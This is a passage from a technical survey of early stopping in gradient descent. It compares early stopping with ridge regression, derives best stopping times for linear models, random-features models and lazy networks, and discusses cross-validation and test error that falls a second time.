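|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.626 | 0.622 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 3.9% |

The absolute gap is largest at n = d, where the eigenvalues extend down to zero. At n/d = 1/2, most of the error comes from directions that neither method can learn, so the relative gap is small. When n/d is very large or very small, the nonzero eigenvalues are nearly equal and the gap disappears. Because the differences are this small, Advani and Saxe could use the best ridge model as a stand-in for the best stopped one.

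### Training with a penalty removes the rise

Gradient descent can also minimise the ridge loss. Each mode then learns at speed λ + κ, and the fraction learned rises steadily from 0 to λ/(λ + κ). If κ is at least κ*, this final value is no larger than the mode's best fraction, so the mode's error falls throughout training. If κ is below κ*, every mode with a positive eigenvalue eventually passes its best fraction, and the test error rises late in training as before.

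Stark and Steinberger prove that, for gradient descent with constant steps, the error falls steadily when κ ≥ κ*. At κ = κ* it falls to the error of the best ridge model, so stopping early only makes the model worse. They favour this method because extra computation always improves the result. The user has to choose κ instead of a stopping time, and Stark and Steinberger estimate κ from the data with less computation than cross-validation would need. Each step takes about n·d operations, while solving the ridge equations directly takes about n·d·min(n, d), so gradient descent needs less computation if it takes fewer than min(n, d) steps.

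Sonthalia and colleagues independently found the same threshold for general step-size schedules. They tested it on the pixels of 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR10 colour photographs, with labels generated from a random linear model plus noise. Early stopping helped under most schedules when there was no penalty or the penalty was half of κ*. When the penalty was 1.5 times κ*, the test error fell until training converged.

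They also suggest that a penalty below κ* combined with early stopping might beat the best ridge model. This is impossible on average over coefficients with equal variance in every mode, because ridge regression with penalty κ* already learns the best fraction of each coefficient. It can happen for a particular target. Stark and Steinberger note that their own results fail if, for example, the true coefficient vector lies along the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix.

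### Targets in the high-variance directions

Suppose the three-mode example keeps its eigenvalues, noise and total signal, but all the signal moves to the mode with eigenvalue 1, so that its squared coefficient is 3. The best stopped model has an error of 0.28, near t = 2, while the best ridge model has an error of 0.42, near κ = 0.32. Ridge regression needs a small κ to learn most of the strong mode, but a small κ also makes it fit more noise in the modes with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.01. At t = 2, the stopped model has learned 86% of the strong mode but only 18% and 2% of the other two.

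Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) show in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that this advantage can grow without limit as n increases, while the advantage of ridge regression cannot. They consider problems in which the target is linear and the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables without heavy tails. For every ridge penalty κ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which the excess test error of gradient descent is, with high probability, at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The constant depends on the input distribution and on an upper limit for the signal-to-noise ratio, and it can exceed 1.69. The result covers targets in any direction, so it answers the question that Ali and colleagues left open, up to this constant.

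The proof has two cases. If ridge regression would fit noise in too many directions for the sample size, its error is at least a fixed fraction of σ². Predicting zero for every input is then at most a constant factor worse, so gradient descent can stop at t = 0. Otherwise, gradient descent stops at t = 1/κ, and an upper bound on its error matches a known lower bound for ridge regression.

The size of the advantage depends on the spectrum and the target. Suppose the input variances follow a power law, λ_i = i^(−a) with a > 1, and the sum of λ_i^(1−2r)·(w_i*)² stays below a fixed constant. Here w_i* is the true coefficient in direction i, and r ≥ 0 describes how strongly the target favours the high-variance directions. A larger r forces the coefficients in low-variance directions to be smaller.

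Ridge regression leaves a fraction of about κ/λ unlearned in each strong direction, so its squared signal error cannot shrink faster than κ². About κ^(−1/a) directions have a variance above κ, and each contributes noise error of order σ²/n. Making κ² equal to κ^(−1/a)/n gives an error of order n^(−2a/(1+2a)), which no choice of κ can improve, however large r is. Early stopping leaves an exponentially small fraction in the strong directions. The unlearned signal is then mostly in directions with variances near 1/t, and the error is of order

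n^(−2ar/(1+2ar))

No method can achieve a better rate for all targets in this class. Ridge regression also achieves this rate when r ≤ 1 but not when r > 1, a limit called saturation. With a = 2 and r = 3, for example, the error is of order n^(−0.92) for early stopping and n^(−0.80) for ridge regression. Ignoring constants, ridge regression's error is then about 5.5 times larger with a million samples.

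This is consistent with the previous comparison, where tuned ridge regression did better. Ridge regression's ideal case is when the coefficients have equal variance in every direction, and even then it gains at most 21% over early stopping. When the target is concentrated in high-variance directions, early stopping can beat ridge regression by a factor that grows as a power of n.

Both methods can do badly when the inputs have very many weak directions. Wu and colleagues construct a problem in which one direction has variance n^(−0.9) and carries the whole signal, and at least n² − 1 other directions each have variance 1/d. Together the weak directions act like a ridge penalty of about 1/n, which remains when κ = 0 and training runs to convergence. Gradient descent therefore has an excess test error of at least order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, even without label noise. A single pass of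 stochastic gradient descent has an error of at most order (log n)/n.

A negative ridge penalty could offset this built-in penalty, and for some problems the best κ is negative. Wu and colleagues' result covers only κ ≥ 0 and small steps. Larger steps can have a similar effect to a negative penalty. If the step size times λ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots and oscillates around its end point, so the fraction learned is above 1 after an odd number of steps. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent with such steps would also match ridge regression with a negative penalty.

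### Other losses and logistic regression

These comparisons rely on the exact formulas for linear regression. Weaker ones hold for any training loss L that is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, compare the stopped weights w_t with an arbitrary weight vector z. For gradient descent from zero with small constant steps,

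L(w_t) − L(z) ≤ (||z||² − ||w_t − z||²)/(2t)

To prove this, Paik and colleagues show that each step of size η reduces the squared distance to z by at least 2η(L(w_t) − L(z)), and then sum these reductions over the steps. With κ = 1/t, it follows that L(w_t) + (κ/4)||w_t||² is at most the minimum of L(w) + κ||w||² over all w. The stopped weights therefore have a low loss and a limited size. The paper uses the same inequality to derive error bounds for linear, logistic and Poisson regression, which match its bounds for ridge penalties up to logarithmic factors.

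*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any convex, smooth loss, the angle between the stopped weights and the ridge weights with κ = 1/t is at most 45 degrees, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. These bounds are loose, but they hold at every stopping time.

Their main results concern logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each of two labels, +1 and −1. In their model, the true probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), so the labels are random even given w*. The logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows roughly in proportion to the length of w for a wrong one.

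If the inputs vary in at least n directions, some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, despite the noise. Gradient descent can then always reduce the training loss by making this vector longer, so its length grows without limit while its direction converges. The final direction still misclassifies some new inputs, and the loss on them grows with the vector's length, so the test loss goes to infinity. In linear regression, by contrast, the excess test error at convergence is infinite only in the limit n = d.

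Wu and colleagues prove that stopping gradient descent early, at a suitable time, makes the excess logistic loss tend to zero as n grows, for every problem of this form with Gaussian inputs and finite signal variance. The predicted probabilities also approach the true ones, whereas if training runs to convergence, their average squared error stays above a positive constant. The stopping time in the proof depends on the unknown w*, so the theorem shows what a perfectly timed stop can achieve but does not give a practical rule for when to stop.

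Overfitting can harm the direction of the weights as well as their length. Classification error, the proportion of new labels that a model predicts wrongly, depends only on the direction. Wu and colleagues study problems in which few input directions carry signal and the total number of input directions is of order n·ln n. In these problems, every model that classifies all the training examples correctly has a classification error at least of order 1/√(ln n) above the minimum. Such a model therefore needs a number of samples exponential in 1/ε² to reduce this excess to ε, while an early-stopped model needs only a number polynomial in 1/ε.

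A ridge penalty also keeps the weights finite, and Wu and colleagues note that their bounds for early stopping are easy to adapt to it. When the training examples are separable, both methods approach the same direction as t grows and κ shrinks, but their weight vectors need not converge to each other. Under a common condition on the examples closest to the decision boundary, the distance between them tends to zero for suitably matched t and κ. Wu and colleagues also give a dataset of two examples for which the distance grows to infinity however t and κ are matched.

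## How the best stopping time depends on sample size, noise and model size

For a single mode of a linear regression, the best stopping time has an exact formula. The mode's expected error, s²u² + E(1 − u)² with u = e^(−λt) and E = σ²/(nλ), is lowest at u = E/(s² + E). Solving for t gives

t* = (1/λ) · ln(1 + nλs²/σ²)

Advani and Saxe derive the same formula from ridge regression by finding the stopping time at which the model has learned the same fraction of the mode as the best ridge model.

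The best stopping time t* depends on sample size and noise variance only through the ratio n/σ². For a given set of eigenvalues, doubling the number of samples therefore changes t* as much as halving the noise variance. The size of the change depends on nλs²/σ², the ratio of the mode's starting error s² to its final error E.

If this ratio is far above 1, the mode is strong and t* is close to (1/λ)·ln(nλs²/σ²). The growth is logarithmic: ten times as many samples add only 2.3/λ to the best time. If the ratio is far below 1, the mode is weak. Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x for small x, the eigenvalue cancels and

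t* ≈ n·s²/σ²

The eigenvalue λ cancels out of t* because a weak mode's weight has barely moved by then. Early in training, the signal error falls by about 2λs²t and the noise error grows as λσ²t²/n. Both are proportional to λ, so λ affects the size of the gain from training but not the time at which it peaks.

Because ln(1 + x) is less than x for positive x, n·s²/σ² is also an upper limit on the best stopping time for any mode. If all coefficients have variance s², training beyond this time raises the expected error in every mode, whatever the eigenvalues are.

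### One stopping time for all modes

The minimum of the total error is a compromise between the best times of the individual modes. In the three-mode example, with s² = 1, σ² = 10 and eigenvalues held at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the times are:

| n | Best time, λ = 1 | Best time, λ = 0.1 | Best time, λ = 0.01 | Best common time | Excess test error at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.81 |
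| 100 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 1.51 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 12.9 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 24.0 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 0.61 |

Doubling n from 50 to 100 moves the minimum of the error curve from about t = 4 to about t = 7. Halving σ² to 5 while keeping n at 50 gives the same curve as doubling n.

With 50 samples, the best common stopping time is close to the middle mode's best time, but with 1,000 samples it almost equals the slowest mode's. By t = 69, the two faster modes have long since reached their final errors, so only the slowest mode still affects where the minimum lies.

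The time at which test error is lowest also depends on how much the new inputs vary. If they varied as little as the training inputs do, the minimum for n = 50 would come at t = 1.9 instead of 3.9.

Noisier labels take longer to fit because they start with more training error to remove. Advani and Saxe conclude that the time needed to reach a given small training error grows only logarithmically with the noise. If σ² doubles from 10 to 20 in the example with n = 50, the slowest mode's training error falls to 0.001 at time 301 instead of 267, while the best stopping time falls from 3.9 to 1.6. More noise therefore widens the gap between the best stopping time and convergence.

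### How t* depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

In the proportional limit, extra samples also change the eigenvalues. For isotropic inputs with a signal-to-noise ratio d·s²/σ² of 5, minimising the exact error formula gives t* ≈ 1.4 at n/d = 1/2, 3.1 at n/d = 1 and 4.8 at n/d = 2.

Advani and Saxe tested whether t* grows logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio, as it does for one strong mode. They computed t* numerically over a range of ratios and fitted a straight line to the exponential of t*. The line fitted well, but least well around n = d, where the nonzero eigenvalues are most spread out and the single-mode formula is least accurate.

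For very clean data the departure at n = d is large. When n and d differ, the smallest positive eigenvalue stays above λ₋, so t* cannot exceed (1/λ₋)·ln(1 + nλ₋s²/σ²), which is logarithmic. When n = d there is no such gap. The unlearned signal then decays as d·s²/√(2πt), the noise error grows as 0.66σ²√t, and their sum is lowest at

t* ≈ 0.60 · d·s²/σ²

In this case, the best stopping time t* grows linearly with the signal-to-noise ratio. It is about 30 at a ratio of 50, ten times its value at a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 5,000 it is about 3,000, whereas with n/d = 2 it is at most 79.

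Advani and Saxe find that the squared length of the best ridge model's weights also rises steadily with the signal-to-noise ratio, so long weights are not in themselves a sign of overfitting. They suggest that this may explain why, in an earlier experiment on two linear models with different fixed features, the model with longer weights sometimes predicted better. Its features may have exposed more of the signal.

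### Power-law spectra

The variance of image and text inputs often falls off as a power law across directions. Suppose again that the i-th direction has variance λ_i = i^(−a) with a > 1. By time t the model has learned about t^(1/a) directions, so the total noise error is of order σ²t^(1/a)/n.

The unlearned signal lies in the remaining directions. If the sum of λ_i^(1−2r)·(w_i*)² is bounded, as in the comparison with ridge regression, the unlearned signal is at most of order t^(−2r). The two errors balance when

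t* ~ (n/σ²)^(a/(1+2ar))

Substituting this time back gives an excess test error of order (σ²/n)^(2ar/(1+2ar)), the rate found earlier for early stopping. For a = 2, the exponents are:

| r | Growth of t* | Effect of 10 times as many samples on t* | Decay of the excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | n | 10 times longer | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/2 | n^(2/3) | 4.6 times longer | n^(−2/3) |
| 1 | n^(2/5) | 2.5 times longer | n^(−4/5) |
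| 3 | n^(2/13) | 1.4 times longer | n^(−12/13) |

As r increases, the target depends more heavily on the high-variance directions, which the model learns quickly, so extra samples lengthen training less.

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto used this balance to derive a stopping time for kernel regression in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (2007). Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu's rule covers the case r = 1/2, where the squared length of the true coefficient vector is bounded and the unlearned signal is at most of order 1/t. It stops training when the noise estimate (σ²/n)·Σ min(1, λ_i t) reaches a fixed multiple of 1/t. The λ_i are the eigenvalues computed from the training inputs, so the rule needs an estimate of σ² but no held-out data.

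When all coefficients have the same variance s², t* grows in direct proportion to n/σ² for every a. With infinitely many directions, and with the sample eigenvalues replaced by the population variances, the sums become integrals and

t* = C · n·s²/σ², where C = (1 − 1/a) / (2(2^(1−1/a) − 1))

The constant C falls from 0.72 when a is near 1 to 0.5 when a is very large. For a = 2 it is 0.60, the same as for isotropic inputs at n = d, because both cases involve the same integrals.

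Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, find a best time that at first sight contradicts this result. They train a linear model on features with a power-law spectrum, with coefficients of equal variance, and obtain

t* = (β/2)(1 − 1/a)

This contains neither the number of samples nor the number of features. However, they use the gradient of the summed loss. In mean-loss time their formula becomes

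t* = (nβ/2)(1 − 1/a)

which is proportional to n.

Their β also describes a different kind of noise from σ². The labels in their main analysis are noise-free, and training instead adds a random push to every weight at every moment. The strength of this noise is 2/β, so a larger β means less noise. Physicists call this process Langevin dynamics and call β the inverse temperature. The variance that label noise adds to a weight grows at first as t². Injected noise constantly changes direction, so its variance grows as t and raises test error more early on. For a = 2 and s² = 1, the best stopping time is 0.25nβ with injected noise and 0.60n/σ² with label noise. The lowest test error falls with n at the same rate with either kind of noise.

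Kramp and colleagues derived the formula for strong injected noise by replacing the sample covariance matrix with its average. In simulations with 100 samples and 100 features, averaged over 5,000 random datasets, t* grew linearly with β, as calculated. A stronger ridge penalty greatly reduced the late rise in test error but hardly moved the minimum.

### Model size

A larger model can have a shorter or a longer best stopping time, depending on what the extra dimensions contain. In *On Optimal Early Stopping*, Shen, Gao and Ma (2022) found that the best time decreased with model size in their image classifiers, whereas it increased in the linear setting analyzed by Ali and colleagues. To explain the difference, Shen and colleagues studied two linear models with isotropic Gaussian inputs.

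In one, which they call over-informative, the model has more input dimensions than the target needs. The label depends on a few directions, and the total signal S = ||w*||² stays the same as d grows. Each direction then carries on average only S/d of the signal but can still absorb noise. For n much larger than d, all eigenvalues are close to 1 and the single-mode formula gives

t* ≈ ln(1 + (n/d)·S/σ²)

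For n much smaller than d, the nonzero eigenvalues are close to d/n and

t* ≈ (n/d)·ln(1 + S/σ²)

Both expressions fall as d grows and rise as n grows. Neither includes the number of directions that the target uses, because Shen and colleagues average over random orientations of those directions and the inputs vary equally in every direction.

They prove upper and lower bounds on t* with this form, but the bounds are far apart when n is close to d. For S/σ² = 5 and n/d = 1/2, the bounds are 0.06 and 16, while the exact value is about 1.4. A separate calculation for large n and d shows that t* is still of order n/(n + d) near n = d, up to logarithmic factors.

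In the other model, which they call under-informative, the target depends on p features and the model sees only d random combinations of them, with d below p. For Gaussian features, the part of the target that the model cannot see is independent of the part it can see. It therefore acts exactly like label noise, and the effective noise variance is σ² + (1 − d/p)·S. Each visible coefficient has variance S/p. Substituting both into the weak-mode limit n·s²/σ² gives

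t* ≈ n·S / (p·σ² + (p − d)·S)

Adding a dimension now turns some of the effective noise into signal, so t* rises with d.

Shen and colleagues prove that t* lies between half and twice this value when p is several times larger than both n and d. Their condition keeps t* below 1/4, so the theorem covers only very short training. Over the range of d that the condition permits, the formula changes by at most a factor of 9/8, much less than the factor of 4 between the two bounds, so the theorem proves that t* grows with n but not that it grows with d. Support for the growth with d comes from the weak-mode calculation and from their numerical experiments, in which the formula also held for d close to p.

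They then tested whether both patterns hold in neural networks, with 20% label noise throughout. On MNIST they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10 to 60 neurons. On the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained ResNets, a type of deep convolutional network, of various widths. They measured time as the step size multiplied by the number of steps. On all three datasets the best stopping time fell as the network became wider and rose with the number of training images, as in the over-informative model.

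To justify the comparison, the researchers trained networks on clean labels and examined the numbers the networks computed just before the output. Even in a very wide network, these numbers varied strongly in only about as many directions as there were classes, 10 or 100. Very small networks trained unstably on images, so the researchers looked for the under-informative pattern in an artificial dataset with 1,000 training samples and 20 input features, 10 of them informative. On this dataset, the best stopping time of a two-layer network rose with width up to 10 hidden neurons and then fell.

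These experiments agree with the linear models in direction, but unlike those models, the networks learned their own features and minimised a classification loss. Shen and colleagues also recorded only the first minimum of the test error, so they would have missed a lower one later in training. The trend does not extend to all large networks. The larger, deeper networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did best without early stopping. In the two-layer networks of Montanari and Urbani, overfitting begins at a time proportional to the width.

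### Choosing the stopping time from data

The formulas for t* contain σ², s² and the spread of the target over the modes, which are usually unknown, so people usually keep the weights from the step with the lowest error on held-out samples. Many also stop training if the held-out error has not improved for a set number of passes over the data, called the patience.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested which held-out score works best for choosing a model from a classifier's training run. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, with between 0.3 and 50 weights per training sample, and a 50-layer ResNet on two image datasets. For each run they measured the gap between the chosen model's test performance and the best test performance at any point in the full run. No score was best in every case. When every network trained for the full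 number of passes, 20,000 on the tabular data, choosing by the measure of interest, such as accuracy, often gave gaps as small as or smaller than choosing by a loss. When training stopped after 20 passes without improvement, the ranking changed and accuracy-type scores could give larger gaps.

A likely reason is that accuracy on a small held-out set changes only in steps. The patience rule counts a tie as no improvement, so training stops after 20 passes with no change in accuracy, even if the network is still learning.

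Holding out data also shortens the best time. If t* is proportional to n and a fifth of the samples are held out, the best time for retraining on the full dataset is 25% longer than the time found on the remaining samples. If strong modes determine t*, the difference is much smaller.

Leave-one-out cross-validation loses almost no data. It trains the model n times, each time without one sample, and averages the squared errors on the omitted samples. Generalised cross-validation approximates this from a single fit. At each time t it divides the training error by

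(1 − h/n)²

where h is the model's effective number of fitted parameters. For gradient flow, h is the sum over the modes of the fraction learned, 1 − e^(−λt). Both methods estimate the test error of ridge regression correctly in the proportional limit. Since early stopping resembles ridge regression so closely, one would expect both to work there too.

Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that, for isotropic Gaussian inputs and a linear target, the generalised cross-validation estimate differs from the true test error at almost every training time, even with unlimited data. In their simulation with 3,000 samples and 6,000 dimensions, the estimate moved far from the true error late in training, while leave-one-out cross-validation followed the true error closely throughout training.

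The failure comes from the step that makes the approximation possible for ridge regression. Fit a ridge model without sample i, then put the sample back with its label replaced by the model's own prediction. The restored sample has zero error, so the model that minimised the ridge loss without it still does, and refitting changes nothing. This gives the leave-one-out error directly from the full fit:

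(y_i − prediction for x_i) / (1 − H_ii)

where H_ii measures how strongly sample i's label affects its own prediction. Generalised cross-validation replaces each H_ii by the average, h/n.

The restored sample changes the path that gradient descent follows. Its label matches the prediction at step k, but the predictions at earlier steps were different, so the sample changed the weights at those steps. Patil and colleagues recover the correct model by updating the replacement label at every step. They also relate the failure to the hidden penalty of early stopping, which, unlike the ridge penalty, depends on the inputs and therefore changes when a sample leaves the dataset.

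The mode formulas give the size of the failure. For isotropic inputs with n/d = 1/2, d·s² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the true test error, including the noise in new labels, is lowest at t = 1.4, where it is 0.83. Generalised cross-validation gives 1.00 at that time. Its estimate is lowest at about t = 0.5, where the true test error is 0.87, so stopping there raises the test error by about 5%. The estimate gets much worse later because its numerator averages e^(−2λt) over the modes, while its denominator squares the average of e^(−λt). As t grows, a few slow modes dominate both averages and the ratio increases without limit.

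Leave-one-out cross-validation works under weaker assumptions. Patil and colleagues prove that it estimates the test error correctly at all steps at once, even for a nonlinear target, if the total training time is bounded and the number of steps grows somewhat more slowly than n. As n grows, the test error at the step with the lowest leave-one-out error therefore approaches the lowest test error on the training path.

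When d is proportional to n, running leave-one-out cross-validation directly for k steps takes about n³k operations. Patil and colleagues give an exact shortcut that takes about n³ + n²k + nk² operations, which is roughly 700 times fewer for 3,000 samples and 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. But the shortcut requires a full eigenvalue decomposition, which takes more computation than solving the least-squares problem outright, so they present it as a starting point for faster methods.

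Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, avoid both held-out data and repeated training. They start from an upper bound on the average absolute error on new samples, which for a linear model is

(average absolute training error) + 2C·||w||/√n + a constant

Here C is a bound on the typical length of an input. The middle term comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions a model can represent can fit random labels. For linear models it is proportional to the length of the weight vector. During training the absolute training error generally falls while the weight vector grows, so the bound has a first minimum, and the rule stops there or slightly before. The position of this minimum depends only on the training data and C, so one can find it numerically without running gradient descent.

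If one group of eigenvalues is much larger than the rest, the stopping time is approximately (1/λ₁)·ln(Γ/Ω). Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, Γ measures how fast the strong modes reduce the training error at the start, and Ω combines the growth of the weights with the effect of the weak modes. This resembles the single-mode formula for t*, with a ratio computed from the data in place of the signal-to-noise ratio.

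Hoang and colleagues tested the rule on the task of distinguishing handwritten threes from fives. They trained a small network on 10,000 images, froze all its layers except the last, reset that layer to zero and trained it again as a linear model with 10 weights. The rule gave a stopping time of 342 steps, about 3.4 in mean-loss time, while the error on 1,900 test images was lowest at 356 steps. For zeros and ones, the rule gave 415 steps, and test error was lowest at 418.

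These are easy cases, because a model with 10 weights and 10,000 samples hardly overfits. For threes and fives, the test error was 0.1166 at the recommended time and 0.1172 after full training, so stopping at almost any later time would have done nearly as well. The rule works better with more samples per weight. When there are more weights than samples, the bound rises almost from the start and the rule recommends no training. With heavy-tailed inputs, it recommended no training even with 512 samples and 256 weights.

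## Two-layer networks whose first layer is fixed or barely moves

The mode formulas apply to any model whose predictions are linear in the trained weights. This linearity is exact for a random-features network, whose first layer stays at its random initial values, and approximate in the lazy regime, where the first-layer weights move only slightly.

### Regression on the hidden activations

Write z_i(x) = ψ(w_i·x)/√m for the scaled activation of hidden neuron i on input x. If the first-layer weights w_i never change, the network's output is

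f(x) = Σ a_i z_i(x)

This is a linear model with m inputs, one for each neuron. Let Z be the n × m matrix of activations on the training samples. Gradient flow on the second-layer weights is then

da/dt = (1/n) Zᵀ(y − Za)

which is the flow for linear regression with Z in place of X. The factor 1/√m replaces the earlier 1/m. With a fixed first layer, this only changes the unit of time, by a factor of m.

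The modes are now the eigenvectors of ZᵀZ/n, and the weight along each one follows the same exponential path as in linear regression. The weights along directions in which the activations barely vary are therefore again the slowest to learn and fit the most noise. If m is larger than n, training changes the weights along at most n modes and leaves the rest at their initial values.

The error formula needs two corrections that also appear in linear regression. The part of the target that random activations cannot reproduce acts like extra label noise. The activations also have unequal variances, so the modes no longer contribute separately to the test error.

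Advani and Saxe computed the eigenvalues for 1,000 samples with 100 inputs each, passed through 500, 1,000 and 2,000 random neurons. The small eigenvalues roughly followed a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur distribution. With 500 neurons they stayed away from zero, as did the nonzero ones with 2,000 neurons, but with 1,000 neurons they extended down to zero. The 100 largest eigenvalues formed a separate cluster.

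A substitution known as Gaussian equivalence explains the two groups. Bodin and Macris, in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, use it for networks in which n, d and m are all large and in fixed proportion. If w·x has unit variance, they replace the activation ψ(w·x) by

μ (w·x) + ν ξ

where ξ is an independent standard normal draw for each neuron and sample, and the constants μ and ν depend on the activation function. For a rectifier shifted to have mean zero, μ is 0.5 and ν is about 0.3. The linear part of the activations varies in only d directions and produces the d large eigenvalues. The rest behaves like a matrix of pure noise, which has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum.

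A fixed first layer can also make test error rise in a way that does not occur in linear regression on isotropic inputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan study random features that are linear in the input, z = Ax with A fixed. The error in the learned coefficients evolves under the product of two matrices, AᵀA/m and the sample covariance of the inputs. Each matrix is symmetric but their product usually is not, so its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. The length of the error vector can therefore grow for a while even though every mode decays, and even without label noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan call this non-normal overfitting.

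### A first layer that barely moves

If training also changes the first layer, the output is no longer linear in the weights. But suppose the network is very wide, its output is (1/√m) Σ a_i ψ(w_i·x), and every a_i is +1 or −1. In the earlier notation, this is an initial scale of a₀ = √m. Each neuron then needs to move only a distance of order 1/√m to change the output by an amount of order one, because m small changes add up. Over such short distances the output is approximately

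f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σ a_i ψ'(w_i(0)·x) x·(w_i − w_i(0))

where f₀ is the output before training and w_i(0) is the initial weight vector of neuron i. This is linear regression on md fixed features, one for each first-layer weight.

It is easier to follow the n training residuals than the md weights. Let r be the list of differences y_i − f(x_i). Then

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r

where the entry K_ij is the inner product of the features of samples i and j. A function that gives such inner products is a kernel, and this one is known as the neural tangent kernel. For a wide network of rectifiers it is

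K(x, x') = x·x' · (π − angle between x and x') / 2π

because a random neuron is active on both inputs with probability (π − angle)/2π.

Each eigenvector of K/n is a mode, and the residual along it decays as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. A lazy network therefore behaves like kernel regression, so the earlier results on ridge regression and early stopping apply. If both layers train, the kernel is the sum of two kernels, one for each layer.

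The eigenvalues of K/n also determine how long the network takes to fit noise. For inputs of length one, every diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so the n eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1/2 and average 1/(2n). A few modes that describe broad patterns in the data keep eigenvalues of order one as n grows. At least half of the eigenvalues are at most 1/n, so their modes take time of order n or longer to learn. Random label noise is spread evenly over all n modes, so the network cannot fit most of it before a time of order n.

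### Networks much larger than their target

Advani and Saxe's experiment with a 30-neuron target, described in the first section, used random-features networks. The target had 15 inputs, and the noise in its 300 training labels had the same variance as the signal. They trained networks of each size from 50 random starting points. With early stopping, the largest network did best. Overtraining was worst at about 300 hidden neurons, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of samples.

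The same pattern appeared when both layers were trained. Each neuron then has 15 first-layer weights and one second-layer weight, so a network of about 19 neurons has 300 trainable weights, the same as the number of samples. Overtraining peaked near that size. With early stopping, a network of 34,430 neurons, 115 times the number of samples, did well. After very long training, the best network had about 5 neurons.

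At the peak, test error in networks with a fixed first layer kept growing as training continued, as it does in linear regression at n = d. When both layers were trained, it levelled off, but at a much higher value than in smaller or larger networks.

Advani and Saxe then trained networks to tell handwritten sevens from nines, using 1,024 MNIST images with 784 pixels each and squared error on labels of ±1. Larger networks again did better, and size did not hurt any of the early-stopped networks. This experiment is a weaker test of where the peak lies, because training lasted only 5,000 passes over the data, compared with 75,000 to 150,000 in the other experiments, so the slowest modes had little time to fit noise. The largest network also had only 1,740 neurons, not far above the 1,024 at which a network with a fixed first layer should overtrain most. If both layers are trained, a network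 with just two neurons already has more weights than samples on this data.

Very wide networks overfit little, for the same reasons as linear regression with d far above n. At most n directions can fit noise, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is well above zero. Under Gaussian equivalence, the lower edge of the noise-like eigenvalues is proportional to (1 − √(n/m))². This factor is 0.002 at m = 1.1n, 0.09 at m = 2n and 0.75 at m = 54n, the ratio in Advani and Saxe's largest random-features network. As m grows further, the factor approaches 1 and the network approaches kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so adding neurons changes little.

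Advani and Saxe derived a bound on the gap between test and training error that can fall with width once m exceeds n, even without early stopping. The usual bound is too large to be useful here, because a network with more neurons than samples can fit any labels and so has high Rademacher complexity. Advani and Saxe instead considered only the weights that gradient flow can reach from zero. The length of the second-layer weights is then at most proportional to the inverse of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and only min(n, m) directions contribute to it. The resulting bound matches the simulations in shape but does not predict the size of the error.

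The benefit of early stopping depends on how noisy the labels are. Advani and Saxe repeated the random-features experiment with two other signal-to-noise ratios. At a ratio of 0.01, where the labels are almost pure noise, every network with more than 300 neurons could reach zero training error, but none predicted well. At a ratio of 10, the largest network had the lowest test error without early stopping, and early stopping hardly reduced it further. The same network could therefore memorise random labels and also learn a clear rule. The overtraining peak grew roughly in proportion to the noise variance, consistent with the noise term in the mode formula.

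### How test error can fall a second time

Nakkiran and colleagues observed in deep networks the same second fall in test error that Pezeshki and colleagues analysed in linear regression. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that training longer has an effect like enlarging the model, which can also make test error fall again. Heckel and Yilmaz (2021), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, instead attribute the second fall to parts of the model learning at different speeds, as in linear regression.

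They start with linear regression on independent input features, with many more samples than features. Let λ_i be the variance of feature i, w_i* its true coefficient and η_i its step size relative to the other features. The error due to feature i is then close to

U_i(t) = λ_i (w_i*)² e^(−2η_iλ_i t) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−η_iλ_i t))²

and the excess test error is the sum of these terms. This is the mode formula from linear regression, weighted by λ_i because new inputs vary as much as the training inputs do. Heckel and Yilmaz prove a version for discrete steps. In simulations with 700 features, it slightly underestimated the true error, but it became more accurate as the number of samples increased.

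Each U_i has one minimum, and features with small variance reach theirs later. If the minima are far enough apart, the sum has two.

One of their examples has two features. The first has variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the second has variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10, so both contribute 2.25 to the variance of the labels. With σ²/n = 1.5 and equal step sizes, the formula gives this curve:

| Time | Error from first feature | Error from second feature | Excess test error |
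|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 3.5 | 1.41 | 1.93 | 3.34 |
| 40.7 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Convergence | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

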